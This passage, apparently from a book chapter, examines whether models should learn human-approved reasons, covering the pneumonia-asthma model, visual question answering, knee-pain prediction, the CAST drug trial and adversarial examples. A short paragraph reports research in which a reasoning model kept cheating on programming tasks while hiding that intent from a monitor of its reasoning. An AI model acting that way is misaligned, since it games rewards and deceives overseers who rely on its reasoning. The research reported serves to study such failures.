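Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a readable model that adds together scores for each feature and for some pairs of features. Doctors can view each score as a graph. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the other methods in the comparison, and it learned the same asthma pattern. This time, an expert could delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk.

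A better algorithm could not have found this mistake in the same data. The 46 features covered medical history, examinations, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not whether the patient went to intensive care. Doctors could supply the missing information. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Researchers could not ethically have checked by withholding care from some asthma patients.

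Even so, the doctors' knowledge determined only the direction of the correction. The records do not show how many patients with asthma would have died without the extra care, so anyone who redraws the graph needs some other basis for choosing its height.

Other patterns were harder to judge. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate further before changing the model. The risk also jumped at about age 67 and again at about 86. They suggested that retirement might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, though the second jump could also be an artefact of the model. People can think of an explanation for almost any pattern, so a plausible explanation is much weaker evidence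 than what doctors already knew about asthma.

### Training models to look where people look

If people's marks teach a model the right reasons, the model should do better when shortcuts stop working. Research on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures, once seemed to confirm this. These models often ignore the picture and guess from the question, so researchers built a dataset called VQA-CPv2, in which the common answers differ between training and testing. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data.

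Two methods, HINT and SCR, improved accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 percentage points. HINT trains a model to rank the regions of a picture in the same order of importance as people do. SCR penalizes a model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with marks that made no sense. In one version, they reversed people's scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. In two others, they assigned the scores at random, either once or again on every pass through the data. The table gives the accuracy on the test:

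| Marks used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of marks were not statistically significant. A model trained on human marks and one trained on meaningless marks were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

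Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training helped by making the models rely less on which answers were common in training. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9% on the training data, and it also fell on an ordinary test, where the same answers are common. HINT with human marks raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%. On questions answered with a number, which depend heavily on using the right part of the image, it raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.8%.

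To check this account, they replaced the marks with a single extra term in the loss:

$$L=\text{BCE}\big(P(\mathcal A),\mathcal A_{gt}\big)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}\big(P(\mathcal A),\mathbf 0\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the model's scores, *P*(𝒜), are from their targets. The first term compares the scores with the correct answers, 𝒜<sub>gt</sub>. The second compares them with zero for every possible answer, including the correct one. If *λ* is 1 and the correct answer has a score of *p*, it contributes −log *p* − log(1 − *p*) to the loss. This is lowest when *p* is 1/2, so the extra term discourages confidence even in correct answers. The extra term uses no information about where to look, and applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

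They also checked how often a correct answer was properly grounded, meaning that its most influential region was among the three most relevant. With human marks, this was true of only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's. Both figures were higher than with meaningless marks, so the human marks had some effect on which regions the models used, but that effect did not explain the gain in accuracy. Researchers who want to credit such a gain to human guidance need to repeat the training with meaningless guidance and compare the results.

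### Were the tests fair?

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, replied that both the training and the testing were flawed. Many of these models receive a description of the objects that another program has detected, not the picture itself. If that program fails to recognize a cow, training the model to look where the cow is does not help. In GQA, a large dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant information. The usual way of transferring marks to detected objects also relied only on location, and more than half of the objects it selected were irrelevant.

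Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data, marked only objects that matched in content as well as location, and tested the models on questions with complete information. In a test where the common answers had changed, accuracy was 62.5% without marks. Four methods that used the marks, including HINT and SCR, scored between 64.2% and 68.8%. In the usual setup, three of the four had lowered accuracy.

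More precise marks also worked better than marks based on location alone, which suggests that the content of the marks can matter. But the difference was less than one percentage point for HINT and SCR, the two methods that Shrestha and colleagues had studied.

Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit in a second dataset, where people had used a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred picture that they needed to answer a question. They could not say why, partly because this dataset had much sparser information about the objects in each picture. In GQA, a program had generated the questions from a list of the objects in each picture, so what was relevant was known in advance. The marks therefore helped most clearly where the right reasons were known from how the questions were made, but a scientist studying an unexplained disease has no list of what is relevant.

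In a second paper from 2024, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, the same researchers argue that an ideal test would require a model to use the relevant part of the picture and reason correctly about it. Improving only one may not improve accuracy. Existing tests let models succeed without using the relevant part. On one version of GQA with changed answer frequencies, a model answered 44.6% correctly, but about two-thirds of those correct answers were badly grounded.

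### Right reasons and incomplete marks

Tao and Shokri argue that penalizing a model for wrong reasons need not teach it the right ones, because it may replace one wrong reason with another. In their experiments with small datasets, the penalty from Ross and colleagues rarely did better than training on labels alone. They attribute this to unreliable measures of what a model relies on, and to the fact that improving the answers and improving the reasons can push the parameters in opposite directions during training.

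Their own method alternates between ordinary training on labels and a second step, in which the network also processes a copy of the image that shows only the part people have marked. This step trains the network to make its internal features for the full image more like those for the marked part. In one experiment, they trained networks on 100 drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, then tested them on triangles and circles alone. Average accuracy was 62.3% with labels only, 60.6% with the Ross penalty and 81.3% with the new method.

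This method requires people to mark evidence that is sufficient for the answer. Tao and Shokri think this is much easier than listing every mistake a model might make. It is easier with foxes and cats, but the biologist who studied sugar beet could rule out the gel but could not say what an early infection looks like. People who study an unexplained disease will often be in the same position.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, treat people's marks as "weak and potentially incomplete" guidance. Their method divides a picture into 50 regions and searches for a small set that is enough to preserve the model's answer. If the most influential region lies outside the marked area, training reduces its influence. Training also penalizes other selected regions outside the area, but only for the support each one adds. These penalties apply only to pictures the model already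 classifies correctly and confidently.

Accuracy averaged 68.6% with this method and 64.2% with ordinary training across three models and two datasets. Chen and colleagues also tried two controls that used the same marks only to remove or replace backgrounds, without examining what the model relied on. These averaged 67.6% and 67.4%, so simpler uses of the marks achieved most of the gain. The penalties would also discourage a model from using a legitimate feature that nobody had marked, though Chen and colleagues do not claim that the marks include every legitimate feature.

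### Grading written reasoning

Language models can write out the steps that lead to an answer, and people can grade each step instead of only the result. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on school mathematics problems. Grading only the final answers produced about as many correct answers as grading the steps, with less human work. But to get correct steps as well, they needed either human grades for the steps or an automatic grader that imitated such grades. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.4% of those from their best method had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method.

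Judging a model by whether people approve of its written steps makes sense only if those steps describe how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions. When models used a hint, the rate at which their written reasoning mentioned it was often below 20%.

Training on the grades can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With too much of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention, so its reasoning became more acceptable to a reader and less faithful.

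### Whose judgement, and when

Whether a model meets the agreement criterion depends on whose judgement counts. An analyst who knew only the pneumonia records could have accepted that asthma lowers the risk of death, but a doctor would not. The relevant knowledge may also be split between people. A radiologist knows what damaged lungs look like, while only an administrator may know how the hospital assigns its scanners. If they disagree, applying the criterion requires a rule for combining their judgements.

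In the hospital example, the doctors' verdict was good because they knew the symptom was part of the disease. If the disease were new and they did not know this, they might reject the symptom along with the marker. The model would then have to rely on exposure alone, which doubles its error.

It also matters when the experts were asked, because expert opinion changes. A doctor who believed in miasma would have accepted a foul smell as a good reason to predict an outbreak, but most doctors a century later would not. Opinion can also change in a model's favour. Schramowski and colleagues mention that the program AlphaZero discovered Go strategies outside traditional human knowledge. Players might have called such a strategy a mistake at first, then approved of it after studying the program's games. Anyone who reports that experts accepted a model's reasons should therefore say who the experts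 were, what they knew about the subject and the data, and when they were asked.

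## What is lost when the human theory is mistaken

Experts are sometimes wrong, and a model built to satisfy them can take on their mistakes. Before training, a mistaken theory can shape the labels, because doctors who hold it will grade patients according to it. During training, people can penalize the model for using a feature they consider irrelevant because of the theory. A believer in miasma, for example, might have penalized a model for using the source of a town's drinking water to predict disease.

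Once a model is trained, people can reject it because its results contradict the theory. In the study of type 2 diabetes, reviewers who insisted on a beta-cell explanation would have rejected the best model, and the researchers might never have measured the fat cells.

### Knee pain and the radiologists' grades

The effect of labels is clearest in research on knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint's cartilage breaks down. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays on the 0-to-4 Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from studies of white British patients in the 1950s. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the scale doesn't record.

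In 2021 a team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson tried to separate these explanations by training a neural network on knee X-rays to predict patients' reported pain instead of a radiologist's grade. The X-rays came from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Counting each knee at each visit separately gave 36,369 observations. The team developed the network with 2,877 of the people and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black. The pain score came from a questionnaire about activities such as straightening the knee, and ran from 0 (the worst pain) to 100.

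Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on average. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity could account for, the team fitted the equation

$$\text{pain score}=a+b\times\text{severity}+c\times\text{race}$$

where race is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others. The size of *c* is then the gap that remains between patients with the same severity.

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap | Share of the gap accounted for (95% interval) |
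|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% (3–16%) |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% (33–56%) |

The lack of detail in X-rays does not fully explain the fault. About a fifth of the observations also had an MRI scan. In that group, radiologists' scores for the MRI scans accounted for 2% of the gap, while the network accounted for 52% using only the X-rays.

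Ordinary accuracy figures would have made the wrong network look better. A network of the same design, trained to predict the radiologists' grades, explained 87% of the variation in them. The pain network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, though the grades explained just 10%. But a network that copied the grades perfectly would show no errors when tested against them and still account for only 9% of the racial gap.

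### Could the network have been recognizing race?

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that neural networks can identify patients' race from chest X-rays and other scans, and that differences in body-mass index do not explain how. A knee network with this ability could simply predict more pain for Black patients. Pierson's team therefore checked whether the network's predictions still tracked pain among people of the same race, income and education, and found that they did. A one-point difference in the prediction went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain before this adjustment and a 0.83-point difference after it. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial, income and education group.

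This check rules out a network that only recognizes race or social class, but not one that recognizes race and also detects something painful in the knee. A network could identify race perfectly, predict 10.6 points more pain for Black patients, and also detect a sign of damage that is equally common in both groups. It would pass because detecting the damage would make its predictions track pain within each group. Its predictions would also account for the whole gap, even though the groups' knees did not differ.

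The team got better evidence by training a network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned directly that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients averaged 4.9 times as much. The team attributes the difference to the diverse training data, which may have included kinds of damage that are rarer in white patients. A learned link between race and pain could also have contributed.

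The team also looked for artefacts of how and where technicians took the images. Adjusting for the recruitment site, the visit, age, sex, weight, past injuries and several other factors lowered the 0.94 to 0.77. When the team trained the network on images from four of the five sites and tested it on images from the fifth, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grades. Heat maps showed that the network used the space between the bones and the area around that space.

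These results make a crude shortcut unlikely, but neither kind of test is conclusive. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same shortcut can be present in both the original and outside data. *Mask of Truth*, which covered up parts of medical images, points out that a model can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature.

### What is the network seeing?

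Pierson's team acknowledged that they did not know which features of the knee the network uses. Radiologists had scored 19 features of the X-rays, including the overall grade, and together these explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. But controlling for them did not weaken the link between the predictions and pain, so the network isn't merely combining known features in a new way. In The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, Amanda Nelson, an arthritis researcher outside the team, suggests that the network may detect places where bone is starting to harden just below the cartilage.

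The team concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from within the knee. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that the team assumes this without giving a causal explanation, and they mention physically demanding work as another possible source of the gap. The two explanations can overlap, since such work could damage the knee in a way that shows up on an X-ray. Someone trying to prevent the damage would care what caused it, even if a doctor deciding whether to operate might not.

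Later research supports parts of this picture but does not test the central result. *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* compared models that used radiologists' scores for X-rays and for MRIs. The X-ray model was slightly better at assessing pain, which suggests that researchers may have underestimated the link between X-rays and pain. Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, used X-rays from 17,157 patients at Emory University. Their models' predictions were off by an average of about 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale, with only minor differences between racial groups. The researchers did not examine whether the predictions accounted for the racial gap.

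*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) sorted 20,030 Emory patients into three groups by their X-ray grades, pain, age and other illnesses. One group had an average pain score of 8.1 out of 10 despite moderate X-ray grades. Black patients made up 54% of this group, but only 29% and 31% of the other two. Its patients later had knee replacements at a lower rate than those in the group with the worst X-rays, even after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race.

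The mismatch between grades and pain therefore also appears in a large health system, where it is associated with differences in treatment. We can't tell from this study whether the pain comes from the knee, because its measure of the knee was the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, assigned by a deep learning model. If the scale misses a kind of damage, a model that reproduces it will miss that damage too, in far more patients than any radiologist could see.

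### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Mistaken theories did the same kind of harm before anyone used machine learning. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, believing this would save lives. The trial's *Preliminary report (1989)* explained that the beats were an established risk factor, but that nobody knew whether treating them reduced the risk.

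The trial, known as CAST, randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. It accepted only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so by the standard of the theory the treatment was working. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs encainide or flecainide died within an average of 10 months, or 8.3%. On placebo, 26 of 743 died, or 3.5%. The 1991 report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989 (1991)*, divides the deaths by cause:

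| Cause of death | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |

The drugs more than doubled deaths from the problem they were supposed to prevent. The investigators wrote that the mechanism behind the extra deaths was unknown, but because they had counted deaths, they could refute the theory without having another to replace it.

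A model trained to choose drugs, with suppression of the extra beats as the label, could have been extremely accurate while recommending the drugs that killed people. Cardiologists who accepted the theory would also have approved of the model's reasons. The extra beats could still help predict who will die, even though suppressing them does not prevent those deaths.

Philosophers disagree about the lesson of CAST, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes both sides. Jeremy Howick uses the trial to argue that doctors should not base treatment on a theory of the mechanism when the body is complex and poorly understood, and that randomized trials often do better. Bennett Holman replies that this leaves out how the theory became the standard view. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent cardiologist who thought that extra heartbeats led to sudden death,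 had written that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed.

By Holman's account, drug companies supported the cardiologist who led a conference on what evidence new drugs would need for approval. Most speakers favoured accepting suppression of the beats as evidence instead of survival, and the chair prevented critical discussion of the theory. The US drug regulator accepted this standard, although several of its staff had doubts. Companies then promoted favourable studies and in some cases hindered the publication of contrary ones.

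If Holman is right, the human agreement criterion has a further weakness. Someone who consulted cardiologists in the 1980s could have found more agreement than the evidence justified, because the companies had helped to create it. Howick's point still holds, since it took a count of deaths to overturn the consensus, however it came about.

People can also apply a correction too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that CAST justified a warning for patients who have had a heart attack, but that doctors then applied it to heart conditions the trial had not studied. A model trained on their later prescriptions would learn to avoid flecainide in patients with those conditions too, whether or not it harms them.

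### Do stronger models copy their teachers' mistakes?

A capable model might notice that its labels are wrong. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI investigated this by training a strong language model on the answers of a weaker one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2026)* summarizes their main result, which is that a GPT-4-level model supervised only by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. The strong model therefore did more than imitate the weak one. However, *Trust Functions (2026)* notes that models trained this way still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confident errors in the labels can do much more damage when conditions change.

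Whether a student copies an error depends on the kind of error. In the hospital example, suppose one group of doctors grades severity correctly except for random slips with a variance of 1. Another group believes that the pollutant alone determines severity, so they write down each patient's exposure as the grade. Both sets of grades have an average squared error of 1. We then train a model on each set, with the exposure, the symptom and the marker as inputs and plenty of data from the original hospital.

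The random slips average out, so the first model learns the best prediction from the three features and has an error of 1/3. The second model learns to copy the exposure and ignore everything else, because that matches its labels perfectly, and its error is 1. The teachers were equally accurate, but the first model did much better than its teacher while the second did no better.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general result of this kind for students that learn in a linear way. In the simplest case, the student can represent some functions exactly and nothing outside them. Its error is then

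$$\text{student's error}=A+\lVert Pe\rVert^2$$

Here *A* is the error the student would have had with perfect labels, *e* is the teacher's error, and *Pe* is the part of the teacher's error the student can represent. The student filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

A mistaken theory is especially likely to survive this filter because it is usually a consistent rule, such as "only exposure matters", and a model that can represent the truth can often represent a simple mistake too. A more capable student may therefore not help, and a very capable one could learn to predict what its teachers would believe.

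How long the student trains also matters. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed image-processing networks and found that with abundant data, the student first corrected some of its teacher's wrong labels, but further training could make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists early stopping among the student's advantages in earlier theories, along with greater capacity than the teacher and stronger limits on its parameters.

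The teacher's labels can't show when to stop training early. Li and Cai prove a related limit on choosing between teachers. They construct two worlds in which the inputs, the teachers' answers and the trained students are identical, but the correct answers differ. A student trained on the first teacher's labels does better than that teacher in one world and worse in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds, but a limited number of correct labels can. The number needed depends on how much about the teachers remains unresolved, not on the size of the student.

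### When is a ban worth its cost?

Mistaken penalties have a cost that the hospital example makes easy to calculate. Banning the scanner marker adds 1/6 to the error at the original hospital but saves 7/6 if the routing reverses, so the ban lowers the average error if *q*, the chance of reversal, is above 1/8. But this assumes that the experts ban only the marker. The table shows what happens if they make a mistake about the symptom:

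| Features the experts ban | Original hospital | Reversed routing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Marker | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Marker and symptom | 1 | 1 |
| Symptom | 1/2 | 7/2 |

If the experts ban the symptom along with the marker, the error doubles at both hospitals. The model with no bans has an average error of 1/3 + 4*q*/3, so it does better unless *q* exceeds 1/2. The experts would therefore make the model worse in most circumstances, even though they were right about the marker.

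They won't know beforehand whether they have made this mistake. If there is a chance *r* that their ban will also remove the symptom, the average error with the ban is 1/2 + *r*/2. The ban then lowers the average error only if *q*, the chance of reversal, is above 1/8 + 3*r*/8. If *r* is 1/5, for instance, *q* has to be above 1/5 instead of 1/8.

The worst case is the last row of the table, where the experts ban the symptom and overlook the marker. Without the symptom, the model relies more on the marker, whose weight rises from 1/3 to 1/2. At the hospital with reversed routing, the model's error is 7/2, compared with 2 for predicting 0 for every patient. A mistaken ban can therefore make a model rely more on a shortcut as well as deprive it of information.

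### Could researchers do without theory?

Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that nobody can achieve the "theory-free ideal" of setting theories aside and letting the data decide, though the knee study might seem to show that scientists should. Any inference from observed cases to new ones needs background assumptions, because the observations alone do not determine what comes next. In machine learning, people supply these assumptions when they formulate the problem, collect the data, design and train the model, and decide how to evaluate it.

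Srećković, Berber and Filipović, whom Andrews quotes, disagree, holding that machine learning models, unlike traditional statistical models, make no prior assumptions about the mechanism of the thing they predict. This is partly right, since Pierson's team didn't give the knee network a theory of how joints come to hurt. But the team relied heavily on theory in Andrews's broad sense, which includes any knowledge or concept of the subject. They decided that reported pain was a better target than the grade, that an X-ray of the knee was the right place to look, and that they had to rule out race and weight as explanations.

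Andrews also argues that pursuing the ideal is harmful, because researchers who ignore their assumptions mistake statistical artefacts for real structure and arbitrary choices for discoveries. Andrews criticizes a report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute that describes the standard approach as looking for patterns without considering where the data came from. Someone who took that approach at the original hospital would never learn how it assigned its scanners, and would have no reason to distrust the marker.

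This argument shows that people need some theory, but not which one, and it would be a poor defence of the radiologists' grades. A better defence of imperfect theories is that they can be useful until they are replaced. Lange and Kording observe that people often act successfully on incomplete and approximate causal models. They also describe how people learn by proposing several possibilities and then choosing actions likely to distinguish them.

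The theory about extra heartbeats was useful in this second way. It was wrong about the treatment, but it was definite enough for CAST to test. The damage came from doctors acting on it so widely before the test. Pierson's team could likewise use X-rays to test the idea that Black patients' extra pain comes from outside the knee.

### Limiting the damage

One precaution is to discourage a suspect feature without forbidding it. In the hospital example, suppose the marker has weight *c* and the other two features share the remaining weight equally. The error is then 1/2 − *c* + 3*c*²/2 at the original hospital and 1/2 + *c* + 15*c*²/2 with reversed routing. The table compares no penalty, a moderate penalty and a ban when the chance of reversal is exactly 1/8:

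| Weight on the marker | Original hospital | Reversed routing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/6 | 3/8 | 7/8 | 7/16 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When a ban and no ban are equally good, halving the weight is better than either. For other values of *q* up to 1/2, the best weight is (1 − 2*q*)/(3 + 12*q*). Some use of the marker therefore helps on average as long as reversal is less likely than not. People who care more about the worst case than the average may still prefer the ban.

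Someone has to choose the strength of the penalty, and the choice should depend on evidence that the theory didn't produce. Pierson's team did something like this. Their network also had to predict the 19 features that radiologists score, and its loss for each example was

$$(Y-\hat Y)^2+\lambda\sum_j\big(C_j-\hat C_j\big)^2$$

where *Y* is the pain score, the *C*ⱼ are the radiologists' features, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The second term encouraged the network to learn what radiologists look for. But the team chose *λ*, the weight on that term, by how well the network predicted pain in patients outside the training set. If the radiologists' features had made those predictions worse, the team could have reduced their influence.

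The same procedure would fail with the scanner marker if all the patients came from the original hospital, because error there is lowest with no penalty. To choose well, people need data from a hospital with different routing, or at least an estimate of how likely the routing is to change.

Outcomes such as pain and death are valuable because they can show that the experts are wrong. Li and Cai's result suggests that even a modest number of outcomes may be enough to decide which teachers to trust. But outcomes depend on how people were treated. The asthma patients' survival was real, but it reflected their treatment, so the doctors were right to overrule the model that learned from it. CAST avoided this problem by assigning the drugs at random.

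People can also train the model with and without the constraint and compare the results in several environments. In the hospital example, banning the marker raises the error at the original hospital but lowers it at hospitals with random or reversed routing, as expected if the marker is a shortcut. Banning the symptom as well raises the error by 1/2 at all three. If a ban raises the error in every environment tested, the experts may have banned something useful, although banning a shortcut that worked at every hospital tested would produce the same pattern.

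The cases on which the two models disagree are often the most informative. In the knee study, some patients had severe pain, as the network predicted, but a low grade from the radiologist, and these patients were more likely to be Black. Pierson's team calculated that using the network's measure instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. They called this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit. A trial that offered surgery to some of these patients could test whether they benefit, even if nobody yet knew what the network was detecting.

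## Useful features that people cannot perceive

The knee network used a region that radiologists also examine, even though nobody knew what it found there. Other networks rely on patterns that people can't see. Researchers learned about these patterns from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a well-known case in which a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda. After researchers changed the pixels too slightly for people to notice, the network identified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

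Attackers can find such changes by keeping the network's parameters fixed and adjusting the image, within a small limit, until the network gives the answer they want. This is roughly the reverse of training, which adjusts the parameters to fit the images.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up over many pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight, whose average size is 0.1, and adds the results. Changing every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total will raise it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 3. If the total was −1.5, the probability the model gives to "gibbon" rises from 18% to 83%.

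An adversarial example made for one network often fools others with different designs and training data. This is hard to explain if each network had memorized random noise in its own training images, as researchers first suspected.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks share something real. They call a feature *f* useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it stays correlated after an attacker has made the worst small change, *δ*, to each image. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, the definitions are:

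$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\quad\text{(useful)}$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\;y\cdot f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0\quad\text{(robustly useful)}$$

A non-robust feature, in their sense, meets the first condition but not the second. To find out whether ordinary images contain such features, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the correctly labelled pictures.
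2. For each training picture, they chose a class at random and altered the picture slightly until the network gave that answer. A picture of a dog might become a "cat" to the network while still looking like a dog to people.
3. They labelled the altered picture with the chosen class, here "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on only these pictures and labels.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

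The labels in the new training set look random to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

A harder version of the experiment assigned the wrong labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog was labeled "frog", for example. A network that learned what dogs look like from these data would call ordinary dogs frogs. The new network still classified 43.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 64.4% on ImageNet. It must have learned from the slight alterations, and similar patterns must exist in ordinary pictures, because the test pictures were unaltered.

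In their other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They began with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses attacked images with correct labels. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until this network's internal features for it matched those for the original. They gave the adjusted picture the original's label and trained an ordinary network on these pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's features to guide the adjustments.

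| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under a weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Normal, on pictures with the robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Normal, on pictures with an ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% |

The last two networks were trained the same way, so the difference between 48.2% and 0.8% came from the training pictures. But the protection is limited. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), a stronger attack reduced the accuracy of the network trained on robust features to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

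### Did the answers leak?

The labels in the mislabelled set came from a trained network, so they may have carried information about it. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that labels can carry such information even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures, with the wrong answers as labels, classified 49.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. Wallace also used a network that classifies handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing. A new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 91% of digits correctly.

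*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied that features pass between the networks, as the original team had proposed. A half-trained network may associate green with frogs and call a horse on grass a frog. A new network trained on that answer learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. The leaked association helps the new network only because it is useful in ordinary pictures.

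This is a good answer about usefulness, but people can see green. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, therefore measured how much a simple model could learn from robust features alone. With random labels, the model reached 23.5% accuracy, so some robust information had leaked into that dataset. With labels assigned by the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-rule labels is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3% from the random labels.

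Some adversarial examples exploit defects in a single network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered pictures to fool one network while ten others still answered correctly. These pictures fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. Training on them with the fixed rule gave an accuracy of 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary ones. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

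Crawford and colleagues found that the mixture depends on the size of the change. They checked whether each successful attack on a network also affected four others trained in the same way. When attackers could change each colour value by up to 3/255 of its range, 32% of successful attacks barely affected the other networks, compared with 0.1% when the limit was 8/255.

### Useful under which conditions?

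Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help under several methods of training. Besides ordinary training with labels, they tried three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures: recognizing two versions of the same picture, filling in hidden parts, and removing noise. They then measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what each network had learned, and divided that by the accuracy obtained with normal pictures. In the worst of the four cases, this ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

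One study found that whether a network learns a non-robust feature depends heavily on the training method, and concluded that such features are shortcuts tied to one method. The finding doesn't show that these features fail to predict the target. For example, a faint pattern could be a real sign of a disease and still be useless for filling in the hidden part of a scan.

For a hospital, the more important question is whether the feature keeps working when the images change. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the mislabelling experiment with random labels on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on non-robust features were right 59% of the time on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% of the time on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. (These figures average the accuracy for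 each class.)

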